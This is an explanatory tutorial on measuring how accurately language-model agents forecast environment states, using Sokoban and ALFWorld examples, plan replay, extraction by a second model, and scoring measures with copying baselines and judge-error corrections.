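# Checking the states that language-model agents imagine against the real environment

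## What an imagined state is and what it is compared with

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action in some environment (a game, a web browser, a phone), reads the result, and chooses the next action. Before acting, the model often describes how it expects the environment to be afterwards. This description is the agent's imagined state. Anyone who can run the same actions from the same starting point can compare the description with the actual result and measure how far off it was.

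Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until they sit on marked target cells. In one level from *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the player starts at (2, 2), the box is directly below at (3, 2), and the target is at (4, 3), counting rows and columns from zero at the top left. Suppose an agent plans "down, right" and predicts that the box will end up on the target. (This wrong prediction is invented; the model in the paper gets the level right.) The first move pushes the box to (4, 2). The second does nothing because there is a wall to the player's right, and even without the wall, a player standing above the box couldn't push it sideways. The box stays at (4, 2), one column to the left of where the agent predicted.

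Real replies contain mistakes like this. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models that take images as well as text, and they print a Sokoban reply in which the model describes a box to the player's right and a target to the left of that box. The model predicts that "the player will push the box to the target" and answers with the moves up, down, left. If its description is correct, these moves can't push the box to the target, wherever the walls are. The player must stand to the right of the box to push it left, and none of the three moves takes the player further right.

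The idea of trying out actions mentally is much older than language models. Yu and colleagues trace it to psychology and neuroscience, citing Edward Tolman's 1948 paper on cognitive maps in rats and men and the concept of "vicarious trial and error", which means weighing possible futures without living through each one. In computing, they point to Richard Sutton's Dyna of 1991. A Dyna system collects real experience, uses it to train a world model (whatever a system uses to predict the next state), generates simulated experience from that model, and improves its behavior on both. Dyna used its imagined states as training data, whereas a language-model agent describes its imagined states in words just before it acts, so people can read and check them.

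### States, actions and dynamics

The *state* s(t) is everything about the environment at step t that matters for what happens next. In one-box Sokoban that is very little: *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) defines it as the player's position and the box's position, with the walls and targets as a fixed layout around them. The *action* a(t) is the move the agent makes. The *observation* o(t) is what the agent receives from the environment, which may be less than the whole state. The *environment dynamics*, written T, are the rule that takes a state and an action and fixes what follows. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), defines this rule as a probability for each possible next state. In symbols, the true next state is

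s(t+1) ~ T(s(t), a(t)),

where "~" means "drawn from". A hat marks the agent's version, so ŝ(t+1) is the imagined next state. For a plan of d moves the agent may describe ŝ(t+1), ŝ(t+2) and so on up to ŝ(t+d), or only the last of them.

A model's reply contains its reasoning as well as its move. Yu and colleagues use the same letter for the full reply and for the move they extract from it, while Wang and colleagues use separate symbols. Only the move reaches the environment, so the action symbol a(t) is best kept for the move alone.

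The prompt in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) lists Sokoban's few rules. The player moves one cell up, down, left or right and can't enter a wall. Moving into a box pushes it one cell in the same direction if no wall or other box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes. For example, a player at (2, 3) who moves right into a box at (2, 4) ends at (2, 4) with the box at (2, 5), if (2, 5) was empty. Some pushes are irreversible because a box in a corner can't be moved out.

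These rules are deterministic, so T assigns all its probability to a single next state, and one replay shows whether a forecast was right. When the dynamics are random, a replay yields only one of several possible next states, and a sensible forecast can miss it. FrozenLake, a grid game about crossing ice without falling into holes, has an optional setting in which the player may slip sideways. Wang and colleagues turned it off to make the game deterministic, but their prompt still describes the tiles as slippery. A model that relied on this description would be forecasting under a rule the environment doesn't follow, so it is worth checking the prompt before attributing a false imagined state to the model.

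### What the agent can see

In Sokoban, the agent sees every wall, box and target. The observation therefore contains the whole state, and researchers call such an environment *fully observable*. A model that gets the level as a picture still has to read the picture correctly.

ALFWorld is a text version of a household in which an agent must find objects, sometimes heat, cool or clean them, and put them somewhere. The agent reads that there is a drawer in the room but learns what is inside only by going there and opening it. Until then, the drawer's contents are part of the state but missing from the observation, which is called *partial observability*.

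ALFWorld also has rules about which actions work. In the prompts from *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), the agent must be at a receptacle (a drawer, a fridge, a countertop) to open it or take something from it. It must be holding an object to move, heat, cool or clean it, and it can't go to where it already is. When an action breaks one of these rules, the environment returns "Nothing happens." and the state doesn't change. An action's *executability* is whether it takes effect at all.

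An imagined state in ALFWorld can be wrong about the environment's rules or about where objects are, and Chen and Chen report an example of each. In one episode, an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B is at a garbage can and considers going to that same garbage can. It imagines arriving and seeing the CD it needs, but the environment returns "Nothing happens." The agent had enough information to predict this, so it got the rule wrong. In another episode, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B has to put a watch in a safe. It imagines one watch on the armchair and another on the dresser. It goes to the armchair, finds no watch there, and eventually finds one in a drawer. The dresser did hold a watch, but the agent never went there. The agent guessed wrong about the armchair but made no mistake about the rules, since going to the armchair worked as it imagined, and an armchair is a reasonable place to look.

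A single reply can contain both kinds of claim. In an ALFWorld example from *Dyna-Mind*, the agent is in the middle of a room looking for a book. It imagines a dining table holding "book 3", a credit card, three pens and a vase, which is a guess about contents. It also imagines opening drawer 1 and finding it empty. The actions available to it at that moment include going to drawer 1 but not opening it, so this forecast is wrong whatever the drawer holds.

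*EvoBelief* (2026) builds this distinction into the agent. The agent keeps one record of what it believes about the current situation, which it clears at the start of each episode. It keeps a second record of how the environment responds to actions, which it carries over between episodes. For example, a wrong guess about a drawer belongs in the first record, and a wrong belief about what happens when a box is pushed belongs in the second.

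Partial observability also makes the meaning of "state" less clear in published work. Yu and colleagues note in a footnote that the inputs they call states are technically observations. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the text an environment returns as the environment's state. For ALFWorld, the comparison is therefore usually between an imagined observation and the one the environment returns. The simulator holds the full state, which the agent never sees, and Chen and Chen use it to compute the best possible plan from the true location of every object.

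### Describing the present and predicting the next state

An agent can know the rules perfectly and still predict the wrong next state because it is wrong about the current one. For example, it may apply the pushing rule correctly but think the box at (3, 2) is at (3, 1). *State estimation* is describing the current state correctly from what the agent observes, and *transition prediction* is describing the next state correctly given the current state and an action. A false ŝ(t+1) alone doesn't show which of them failed, so it helps a great deal if the agent has also written down ŝ(t), its estimate of the current state.

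Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe only the present state or predict only the next one before acting. On a navigation task in a simulated 3D home, describing the present worked better, with a success rate of 0.74 against 0.62. On manipulation tasks with a robot arm, the version that only described the present never succeeded, while the one that only predicted the next state reached 0.82. Success rates don't measure how accurate the descriptions were, but these results suggest that the two abilities matter to different degrees in different tasks, which is a reason to score them separately.

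The label ŝ(t+1) refers to two different texts. The agent writes the first at step t, as a forecast of the next state. It writes the second one step later, as a description of that state based on the new observation. Wang and colleagues note that their agent writes the second from scratch rather than reusing the first. Only the first is a forecast, so scoring the second would credit the agent with predicting something it had already seen.

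### Where imagined states turn up

Many imagined states appear in free reasoning, the running text a model produces before its answer. In the *Dyna-Mind* reply to the Sokoban level above, the agent considers "down", imagines two continuations, describes where the player and the box will be along each, and estimates the chance of success. It settles on "down, left, down, right". That sequence is the *chosen branch*, the imagined line of play on which the agent bases its next action, although it sends only the first "down" to the environment. Researchers usually use a second language model to find the chosen branch and its predicted outcome in the text.

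Free reasoning can also describe the imagined state only partly. *Dyna-Think* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group on agents that operate a computer, gives an example that begins "After opening the terminal" and goes straight on to a command for copying a file. Those opening words are the only description of the imagined state, in which the terminal is open and ready for a command.

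Other researchers require the model to fill in fields. In *VAGEN*, the reply has separate fields for the current observation, the reasoning, the predicted next state and the answer, and during training the model earns a small reward each turn for following the format. How specific a field's contents must be depends on the prompt. The Sokoban prompt in *Beyond Prediction* (2026) has the model state where the box and target are relative to the player, and its sample prediction puts the target to the left of the box, which would be true whether the target was one cell away or three. The prompt in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) has the model redraw the entire grid as it will look after the planned moves, so a single misplaced symbol counts as an error.

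An agent may perform worse when it describes states in a format that is easier to check. When Wang and colleagues had their 3-billion-parameter model describe Sokoban states in ordinary sentences, it solved 61% of levels. It solved 49% with grid symbols and 28% with a structured list of coordinates, the easiest of the three formats to check. The researchers suspect that the model, working only from an image, couldn't read off coordinates reliably.

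The remaining option is to use a separate prompt for each action the agent is considering. Chen and Chen tell the model that it is a world model for a household, give it the task, the recent history and one candidate action, and ask for the exact observation the environment will return. The prompt includes seven sample observations, one of which is "Nothing happens." In another prompt, they show the model its forecast and ask it to rate the action from 1 to 9. This is *self-simulation*, because the same model forecasts the outcomes and then chooses among the actions. It produces a forecast for every candidate, including those the agent rejects, whereas a required field normally covers only the moves in the answer.

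In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu and colleagues train a world model separate from the acting model to forecast states. The agent interacts with this world model for several steps, with each imagined state feeding into the next. Errors in these forecasts come from the world model, so they aren't evidence of the acting model's beliefs.

### True, useful, and acted on

A replay shows whether an imagined state is true, which is a separate question from whether the plan helped. In the opening example, the forecast was false, but the box ended up one cell from the target instead of two, and "left, down, right" would still solve the level. A forecast can also be correct when the plan does harm. On the same level, an agent could walk around underneath the box with "left, down, down, right", push it up twice, and correctly predict that it will be at (1, 2). That cell is against the top wall, so the player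 can never get above the box to push it back down, and the level can no longer be solved. Yu and colleagues add correctness and progress together in one simulation score, which makes cases like these hard to tell apart.

A third question is whether the model acts on the state it writes. Sometimes it clearly does. The imagined arrival at the garbage can raised that useless move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, enough to overtake the right move, which was to pick up the CD. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested the link in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks where the right command depends on locks that change during the episode. They gave the agent reasoning written for a history that differed from its own in one lock value, and the agent followed the reasoning rather than its own history. Replacing the reasoning with an accurate table of the state did not bring the same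 benefit. When the models worked without reasoning, the state they could report poorly predicted their actions. These results cover only two small models and one kind of task, but they make it unsafe to assume that a correct written state determines the action. Checking whether it does requires other methods, such as probes, which are small classifiers that read facts from a network's internal activations.

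## Extracting the imagined state and replaying the plan

To check an imagined state, someone has to find it in the agent's reply, run the plan it belongs to, and compare the result with the forecast. Yu and colleagues laid out a procedure for this in *Dyna-Mind* in October 2025. They apply it to every turn of an episode:

1. A second language model reads the agent's reply and picks out the chosen branch, as a list of actions, along with the agent's description of where that branch leads.
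2. A program runs those actions in the environment, starting from the state the agent was in when it wrote the reply.
3. A language model compares the description with the state the environment actually reached and returns a score between 0 and 1, which also includes credit for progress.

An episode's score is the average over all its turns. The researchers used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct for the extraction and the grading, and did not use it for anything else in their experiments.

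In step 1, the second model must fill in a short form with every action in the branch, the "last observation" and the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. If the agent never says which branch it prefers, the second model takes the one with the highest estimated success. In ALFWorld, where a reply may mention objects in several places, the second model merges these mentions into one description.

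The plan is easier to extract than the imagined state. Agents in *Dyna-Mind* write the plan between fixed markers, and during training Yu and colleagues extract it with a program. The imagined state has no markers, so a second model has to extract it. The plan is worth extracting with both the program and the second model. If the second model's version differs from the marked plan, or doesn't start with the action the agent sent to the environment, then either the extraction failed or the agent reasoned about one plan and acted on another.

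### A four-move plan, replayed

The Sokoban level from *Dyna-Mind* illustrates the procedure. The target is at (4, 3) in (row, column) coordinates, and the agent's plan is "down, left, down, right".

| Move | True player position | True box position | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | the same positions |
| down | (3, 2) | (4, 2) | player at (3, 2), box pushed to (4, 2) |
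| left | (3, 1) | (4, 2) | player at (3, 1), box still at (4, 2) |
| down | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | player at (4, 1), box unchanged |
| right | (4, 2) | (4, 3), on the target | player at (4, 2), box on the target at (4, 3) |

The agent gets every position right, but its reply can be misread in two ways. After the third move, the agent writes only that the box is unchanged, so the reader has to carry (4, 2) forward from the previous line. The reply also contains a rejected branch, "down, left, down", which is identical to the first three moves of the chosen one. A reader who confused the two branches would record (4, 2) as the box's final predicted position and mark a correct forecast as wrong.

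The replay includes three moves that the agent hasn't committed to, so the experimenter has to run it in a copy of the game or undo it afterward. The episode continues from the state after the first "down", where the agent may well change its plan.

### The last state or every state

In their main text, Yu and colleagues describe extracting an imagined state for every action in the plan and comparing each with the true state. In the prompts they print, however, they ask for only the state after the last action. They left some passages out of the printed prompts, so this isn't conclusive, but their published scores are probably based on final states alone.

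Comparing the states after each move matters because errors can cancel. As an invented example, suppose the agent had predicted that the third move, "down", would take the player to (4, 1) and put the box on the target at (4, 3), and that "right" would then take the player to (4, 2) and leave the box where it was. The predicted final state is correct in every coordinate, but the box moves one turn too early, with nobody pushing it, and stays still when the player actually pushes it. A comparison after each move would catch these errors, which a comparison of only the final states would miss.

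Recording the true states takes almost no extra work, since the replay passes through all of them. Extracting the imagined states is harder, because few replies describe every step as fully as this one. A sensible compromise is to extract every state the agent describes, leave the missing ones blank, and report the final state separately, so that results remain comparable with those of Yu and colleagues. Missing states matter less in ALFWorld. Yu and colleagues built their training examples from search trees that went up to five moves deep in Sokoban but only two in ALFWorld, so a model that plans in the same way can omit only one intermediate state there.

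A simpler option is to check one action at a time. In *Dyna-Think*, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the agent's written simulation with the states before and after its action. GPT-4o wrote a critique for use in training and gave no score.

### Which forecasts to collect

Extracting forecasts from free reasoning doesn't require changing the agent's prompt, so an experimenter can score old logs, and the measurement doesn't alter the agent's behavior. Required fields, as in *VAGEN*, make the forecast easy to find but not necessarily easy to interpret. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), a model writes ordinary sentences forecasting the next state and reward for each available action. A program can tell where such a forecast begins and ends, but somebody still has to work out which cell "next to the box" refers to.

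Whether to check only the chosen branch or all branches depends on the question. The chosen branch contains the forecast behind the action, so checking it shows whether the agent acted on a false expectation. But it is a biased sample of the agent's forecasts, because the agent picks the branch that looks best, and some branches look best because the forecast is too optimistic. The sample may also be biased toward accurate forecasts, if agents think harder about the branch they end up choosing.

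Asking for a forecast of every candidate action, as Chen and Chen do, is better than relying on the branches an agent rejects in free reasoning, because there the agent decides which alternatives to mention and how carefully to describe them. Each of their 1,590 decision points has four candidate actions, including one that can't be executed, so each model makes 6,360 forecasts. This design requires one extra model call per candidate, and because the forecasts come from a separate prompt, they may differ from what the agent would have imagined in its own reasoning.

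### Getting back to the same state

The comparison is only valid if the replay starts from the state the agent was in. Chen and Chen start a fresh copy of the game, repeat all the actions taken so far, and then execute the candidate. In their full episodes they do this for every candidate at every step. This takes little compute in a text game: building all 1,590 decision points, including the search for optimal plans, took about 20 minutes on ordinary processors. If a simulator can save and reload its state, reloading is faster than repeating the actions.

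Before running the plan with either method, the experimenter should compare the observation after the reset with the one in the agent's log. If they differ, for example because of a different random seed, the replay will produce the true next state for a situation the agent was never in.

Slower environments limit how much one can replay. Yu and colleagues report that an average episode takes 15 to 20 minutes in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a virtual phone, so repeating the episode from the beginning at every turn would take very long. On a live website, it may be impossible to return to an earlier state once the agent has sent a message or placed an order. One can then check only the state the agent imagined for the action it actually took, by comparing it with the page that followed.

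Running a few replays twice is a good test of whether an environment is deterministic. Some environments have random variants. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), a study of language models in text grid worlds, includes one with "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one.

Suppose each move fails 20% of the time and leaves the player in place. In a single replay, a sensible one-move forecast will appear wrong 20% of the time, and a four-move plan will run exactly as written in only 41% of replays (0.8 to the fourth power). The experimenter should therefore repeat the replay and compare the forecast with the distribution of outcomes. With N replays, the margin of error on an outcome's frequency p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 8 percentage points for p = 0.8 and N = 100. If the environment's code contains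 the probabilities, it is better to read them there than to estimate them.

### What the agent leaves out

Suppose the agent in the worked example had written only "the box will be on the target". It would have given the box's position correctly but left out the player's. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the missing position, since pushing the box right onto (4, 3) leaves the player at (4, 2).

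The extraction model shouldn't fill in positions that the agent's reply leaves out. If it does, the agent's score will partly reflect the extraction model's knowledge of Sokoban. The prompt in *Dyna-Mind* carries some risk of this, because it includes the rules of the game and asks for a "detailed, comprehensive description" of the imagined state. One safeguard is to have the extraction model quote the words that support each position, and to check with a text search that the quotation occurs in the reply. An earlier position should be carried forward, and counted as stated, only if the reply says it is unchanged.

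Each fact then has one of three values: correct, wrong or unstated. Reporting them takes two numbers, the share of facts the agent stated and the share of stated facts that are correct. A single score that leaves out unstated facts would let an agent score perfectly by correctly describing only the wall next to it, while one that counts them as wrong would partly measure how much the agent writes.

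The same applies to replies that contain a plan but no imagined state. Suppose an agent gives 200 replies, of which 120 describe the final state correctly, 40 describe it wrongly, 30 don't describe it and 10 are unreadable. The agent is right in 75% of the replies that describe the final state and in 60% of all replies. Both figures are legitimate, but a paper that gives only one, without the counts, can't be compared with a paper that gives the other.

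### Replies that nobody can parse

The 10 unreadable replies should be reported separately. A reply may break off at the length limit, contain two contradictory plans, or have a damaged answer format, and none of these is evidence that the agent expected the wrong state. A reply can also follow the requested format and still be unreadable. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), all 792 answers in the main run had the requested format, but the parser could read a value from only 789.

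Parsing failure rates vary too much to ignore. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports parsing failures for many models on multiple-choice tests. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the parser failed on 0.1% of replies to one set of school science questions and on 25.2% of replies to GPQA, a much harder science test. If agents behave similarly, dropping unreadable replies would remove mostly the hard levels and make the agent look better than it is. The requested format also affects the failure rate. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Llama model gave invalid answers in 14% of cases on one dataset when it had to reply with codes, and in 8% with labels.

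These failures can hide much of a model's ability. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistics puzzle competition, automatically scored answers strictly by position, so one missing line could spoil a whole answer. Better parsing of the same replies raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

Papers differ on how to count unparseable replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of its accuracy figures. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, marks them "unknown" and keeps them in the denominator, but doesn't count them as errors. The second policy is better for imagined states, provided that the share of unknowns is reported next to the error rate. Readers need that share because a model with 30% unknowns can't have an error rate above 70%, however bad its forecasts are.

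Parsers usually need repairs once real replies come in. Whoever makes the repairs shouldn't see the true next states, because they may be tempted to rescue the correct replies. After a change, the new parser should run on all replies, including those the old one could parse.

### Errors that look like false beliefs

Some mismatches are only differences in notation. The box in the worked example ends at (4, 3), but an agent that writes the column first will give its position as (3, 4). A program that compares the coordinates will then report a false belief, even though the agent placed the box correctly.

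Coordinate conventions differ between environments. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of very long tasks, puts the column first. The grid in *Represented but Not Used* (2026) does too, and it counts rows from the bottom. The Sokoban prompt in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* explains its coordinates by naming two corners, (0, 0) and (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so the model has to infer the order from the positions it receives. Researchers make mistakes too. In one example in *VAGEN*, Wang and colleagues draw the target to the right of the player but describe it as below the player.

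Positions that the agent copied from its observation can show which coordinate order it uses. If the prompt gives the target as (4, 3) and the agent repeats it as (3, 4), the agent is probably using the reverse order throughout. The player's starting position, (2, 2), doesn't help because it is the same in both orders.

Correcting every coordinate swap automatically would be a mistake, because some swaps are real errors with consequences. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that had to plan a route together, each with a partial map. One listed walls with rows and columns swapped, so that a wall at (3, 1) became a wall at (1, 3). The other never questioned the list, and the misplaced walls shaped the route they agreed on. The safest policy is to score positions as written and report how many mismatches would disappear if the coordinates were swapped.

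The extraction step can introduce errors of its own. In the Sokoban prompt from *Dyna-Mind*, the second model sees a sample reply in which the agent settles on "up", then "left", then "up". The sample answer lists these moves, but the note below it gives the branch as "up", "right", "down". The sample imagined state is also faulty. It puts the player at (4, 3), but a box below at (4, 4) and floor above at (2, 4) would require the player to be at (3, 4). Even with that corrected, the box could not be at (4, 4), because the player's last move was "up" from that cell. A capable model may well ignore these errors and copy what the agent wrote. Yu and colleagues describe no hand check of the extraction, so its error rate is unknown.

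### Checking a sample by hand

People should extract the branch and the imagined state themselves from a random sample of replies, without seeing the second model's version. The sample should cover every agent and environment, and include replies in which the second model found no imagined state, since it may have missed one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* offers a precedent. It checked its parser on 500 replies from different tasks and model families, and reports successful extraction in 98.7% of cases and false positives in 0.9%. Nearly half of the failures were replies with several contradictory answers. Researchers checking imagined states should report separate error rates for the branch and the state, and should distinguish missed statements from invented ones.

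The same sample can correct the headline figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening. Let p be the share of forecasts that the automatic procedure marks correct, q₁ the share of truly correct forecasts that it marks correct, and q₀ the share of truly wrong forecasts that it marks wrong. The hand-checked sample supplies q₁ and q₀, and the estimate of the true accuracy is

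θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a measured accuracy of 50% becomes 33%. A measured accuracy of 30% becomes zero, because a procedure that accepts 30% of wrong forecasts will produce that figure for an agent that is never right. The correction also widens the margin of error, whose square is approximately

1.96² × [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

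where n is the number of forecasts scored automatically and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct forecasts in the hand-checked sample. With 1,000 scored forecasts and 100 hand-checked ones of each kind, the 33% comes with a margin of about 12 points either way. Most of that comes from the small number of hand-checked wrong forecasts, so extra checking should go there first.

Each agent needs its own sample for estimating error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a grading model could tell right answers from wrong ones, using q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. Applying one model's error rates to both can reverse their ranking. Agents that imagine states probably differ in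 a similar way, since some are much harder to read than others. In *Dyna-Mind*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about seven times as much per turn as the paper's own method, so the second model had to find the chosen branch in far more text.

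## Scoring coordinates and object positions

After the imagined state is extracted and the moves are replayed, the remaining step is to compare positions. The result depends heavily on what one counts. For example, the forecast below scores 0 on one reasonable measure and 94% on another.

The example uses the Sokoban level from the earlier sections, after the moves "down, left, down". In this invented forecast, the agent puts the player in the right cell but wrongly predicts that the box has already reached the target.

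| Object | Start | True state | Imagined state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Box | (3, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Target | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |

### Five measures

*Exact match* is 1 if the agent places every object correctly and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0. This measure gets stricter as objects are added. If an agent places each of 30 objects correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole state right only 55% of the time.

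*Object accuracy* gives partial credit. With K objects, it is

(number of objects placed correctly) / K,

which is 2/3 here, because the player and the target are right.

*Moved-object accuracy* is the same share, counting only objects whose true position changed:

(number of moved objects placed correctly) / (number of objects that moved).

The player and the box moved, and the agent got one of them right, so the score is 1/2.

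*Manhattan distance* measures how far off a position is. If an object is really at row r and column c, and the agent puts it at row r̂ and column ĉ, the distance is

d = |r̂ − r| + |ĉ − c|.

The box is 1 cell off in Manhattan distance, which ignores walls and rules, so a small error can matter a lot. In this level, a box at (1, 2) is permanently stuck, but a box one cell lower, at (2, 2), is not.

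*Relation agreement* compares statements such as "left of" and "above". For each pair of objects, one checks whether the first is above, below or level with the second, and whether it is to the left, to the right or in the same column. K objects form K(K − 1)/2 pairs with two relations each, so the score is

(number of relations that agree) / (K(K − 1)).

The three objects here have six relations. The agent gets five right and misses only that the box is to the left of the target.

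When a level has identical objects, such as two boxes, an agent that lists them in the opposite order from the simulator hasn't made a mistake. The scorer should therefore pair the imagined boxes with the true boxes in whichever way gives the smallest total distance.

### A predictor that copies the current state

These scores mean little unless compared with what a forecaster could score without understanding the game. The natural baseline is a predictor that copies the current state as its forecast.

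| Measure | Agent | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Object accuracy | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Moved-object accuracy | 1/2 | 0 |
| Manhattan distance, player | 0 | 3 |
| Manhattan distance, box | 1 | 1 |
| Relation agreement | 5/6 | 2/6 |

Copying places a third of the objects correctly because the target never moves. Its error on the box also equals the agent's, since the box moved one cell and the agent forecast it one cell too far. Reporting only the box error would suggest that the agent forecasts no better than a predictor that ignores the moves.

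Copying the earlier state scores higher when less of the world changes. *LLM-BABYBENCH* (Choukrani, Malek and colleagues, 2025) shows a grid world with 29 keys, balls, boxes and doors besides the agent. If the agent takes one step forward, copying gets 29 of 30 positions right, or 97%. Comparing drawings of the grid symbol by symbol causes the same problem. On the 6-by-6 Sokoban grid, "down, left, down" changes four cells, so copying gets 32 of 36 right (89%). The agent's false forecast gets 34 right, which is the 94% mentioned at the start.

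One can subtract the baseline. If A is the agent's object accuracy and B is the copying predictor's on the same forecasts, then

skill = (A − B) / (1 − B)

is 0 for an agent that does no better than copying and 1 for a perfect one. In the example it is (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/2, the same as moved-object accuracy. The two differ when the agent misplaces something that stayed put. Written out, the skill score equals

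(moved objects placed correctly − unmoved objects misplaced) / (objects that moved),

so it also catches an agent that moves things that should have stayed where they were, which moved-object accuracy misses. It can be negative.

The baseline has to come from the same forecasts as the agent's score, because it changes with the mix of moves. In a level with one box, copying scores 2/3 when the player only walks, 1/3 when the player pushes the box, and 1 when a wall blocks the move. Moved-object accuracy is undefined for blocked moves because its denominator is zero. These forecasts need a separate count, since they test whether the agent recognizes an action that can't take effect.

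For an agent that works from images, the baseline can copy either the true current state or the agent's own description of it. Copying the true state gives the baseline accurate information that the agent may have misread. The agent's description includes its misreadings, so comparing against it shows what the agent's prediction adds to its perception. Both versions are worth reporting if the agent writes down the current state.

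Relations are especially easy to get right by copying them from the earlier state. A step changes one coordinate by one, so "above" or "left of" can change only when two objects move into or out of line. On a large grid with objects far apart, most moves leave most relations unchanged. Even in the small example, "the target is to the right of the box" is true before and after the three moves.

### Published scores on known coordinates

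Choukrani and colleagues scored predictions by exact match and Manhattan distance on BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and movable objects. The model reads a text description that includes the coordinates of every object, the agent's starting cell and direction, and a list of actions from a scripted expert. It then predicts where the agent ends up. Easy levels have a single room of 6 by 6 cells, while most of the harder ones have nine rooms of that size connected by doors. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

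| Model | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.5 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 84.7 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.0 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (70B) | 97.5 | 68.6 | 50.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.8 | 39.4 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what models can do now. Three of them had already nearly finished the easy levels. Choukrani and colleagues compare two models' reasoning on one very hard level, where Claude succeeded and the DeepSeek model failed. Claude wrote down the agent's position and direction after each action. The DeepSeek model's reasoning drifted from the task and at times included doubts about whether the grid description was correct.

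The formula for this score compares only the agent's position. It leaves out other objects and the agent's direction, although Choukrani and colleagues write that Claude predicted direction correctly too. A model could therefore predict that a key stays on the floor after the agent picks it up and still get a perfect score. This fits their finding that models did about as well on levels with "open", "pick up" and "put" instructions as on levels with "go to" instructions. As they point out, opening a door or picking something up doesn't change the agent's position.

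Only the agent's position is scored, so a baseline that copies the starting position would be an exact match only when a route ends where it started. This baseline is a more useful comparison for Manhattan distance, where its error is the number of cells between the start and the end of the route. The results tables list only language models, so it is hard to say whether an average error of two cells is good.

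Choukrani and colleagues also leave unclear which predictions they average the distance over. They describe it as an average over wrong predictions, but their formula includes correct ones, which contribute zero. For their best text format, they report 61.1% correct and a distance of 2.24 cells, averaged over models. A wrong prediction was off by an average of 2.24 cells if the description is right, or about 5.8 cells (2.24 / 0.389) if the formula is right. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the average distance for wrong predictions and the number of them.

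The same experiment shows why it helps to report both measures. Models were right more often when the level was described in JSON, a structured data format, than in ordinary sentences (59.3% against 56.8%), but their average distance was larger (2.65 against 2.34). Including three solved examples in the prompt left the success rate at about 59% but cut the average distance from 3.09 to 2.47.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* reports accuracy for complete next states in Sokoban, which is a harder test. The paper first fine-tunes a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the model's own episodes, with the true states substituted for the ones it had described, and then trains it by trial and error to solve levels. The model's predicted next states matched the true ones 31.9% of the time after fine-tuning, 44.4% after 100 further training steps, and 46.6% on average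 between steps 301 and 500. If a match means the whole grid, copying the current state would score zero whenever anything moved, so even 31.9% would reflect some knowledge of the rules.

### A judge that scores relations

Wang and colleagues needed an automatic score for a different purpose. In *VAGEN*, they rewarded the model during training for describing the current and next states accurately, as well as for following the format. The reward for a turn's descriptions is

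0.5 × m(ŝ(t), s(t)) + 0.5 × m(ŝ(t+1), s(t+1)),

where m is a matching score between 0 and 1. Two perfect descriptions earn 1 point per turn, compared with 10 points for solving the level.

They first computed m with CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image, but abandoned it because it was too insensitive to fine spatial detail to give a reliable reward. This is a serious weakness here because whether a plan works can depend on the one word that differs between "the box is left of the target" and "the box is right of the target".

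They then took the true positions from the environment and used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as a judge that answers YES or NO. For a robot arm, the judge is given coordinates and accepts errors of up to 10 millimeters along each axis. For Sokoban, a program first turns the coordinates into sentences such as "box0 is above and at the same column as the player". These sentences leave out distances, so the judge's verdicts cannot measure them.

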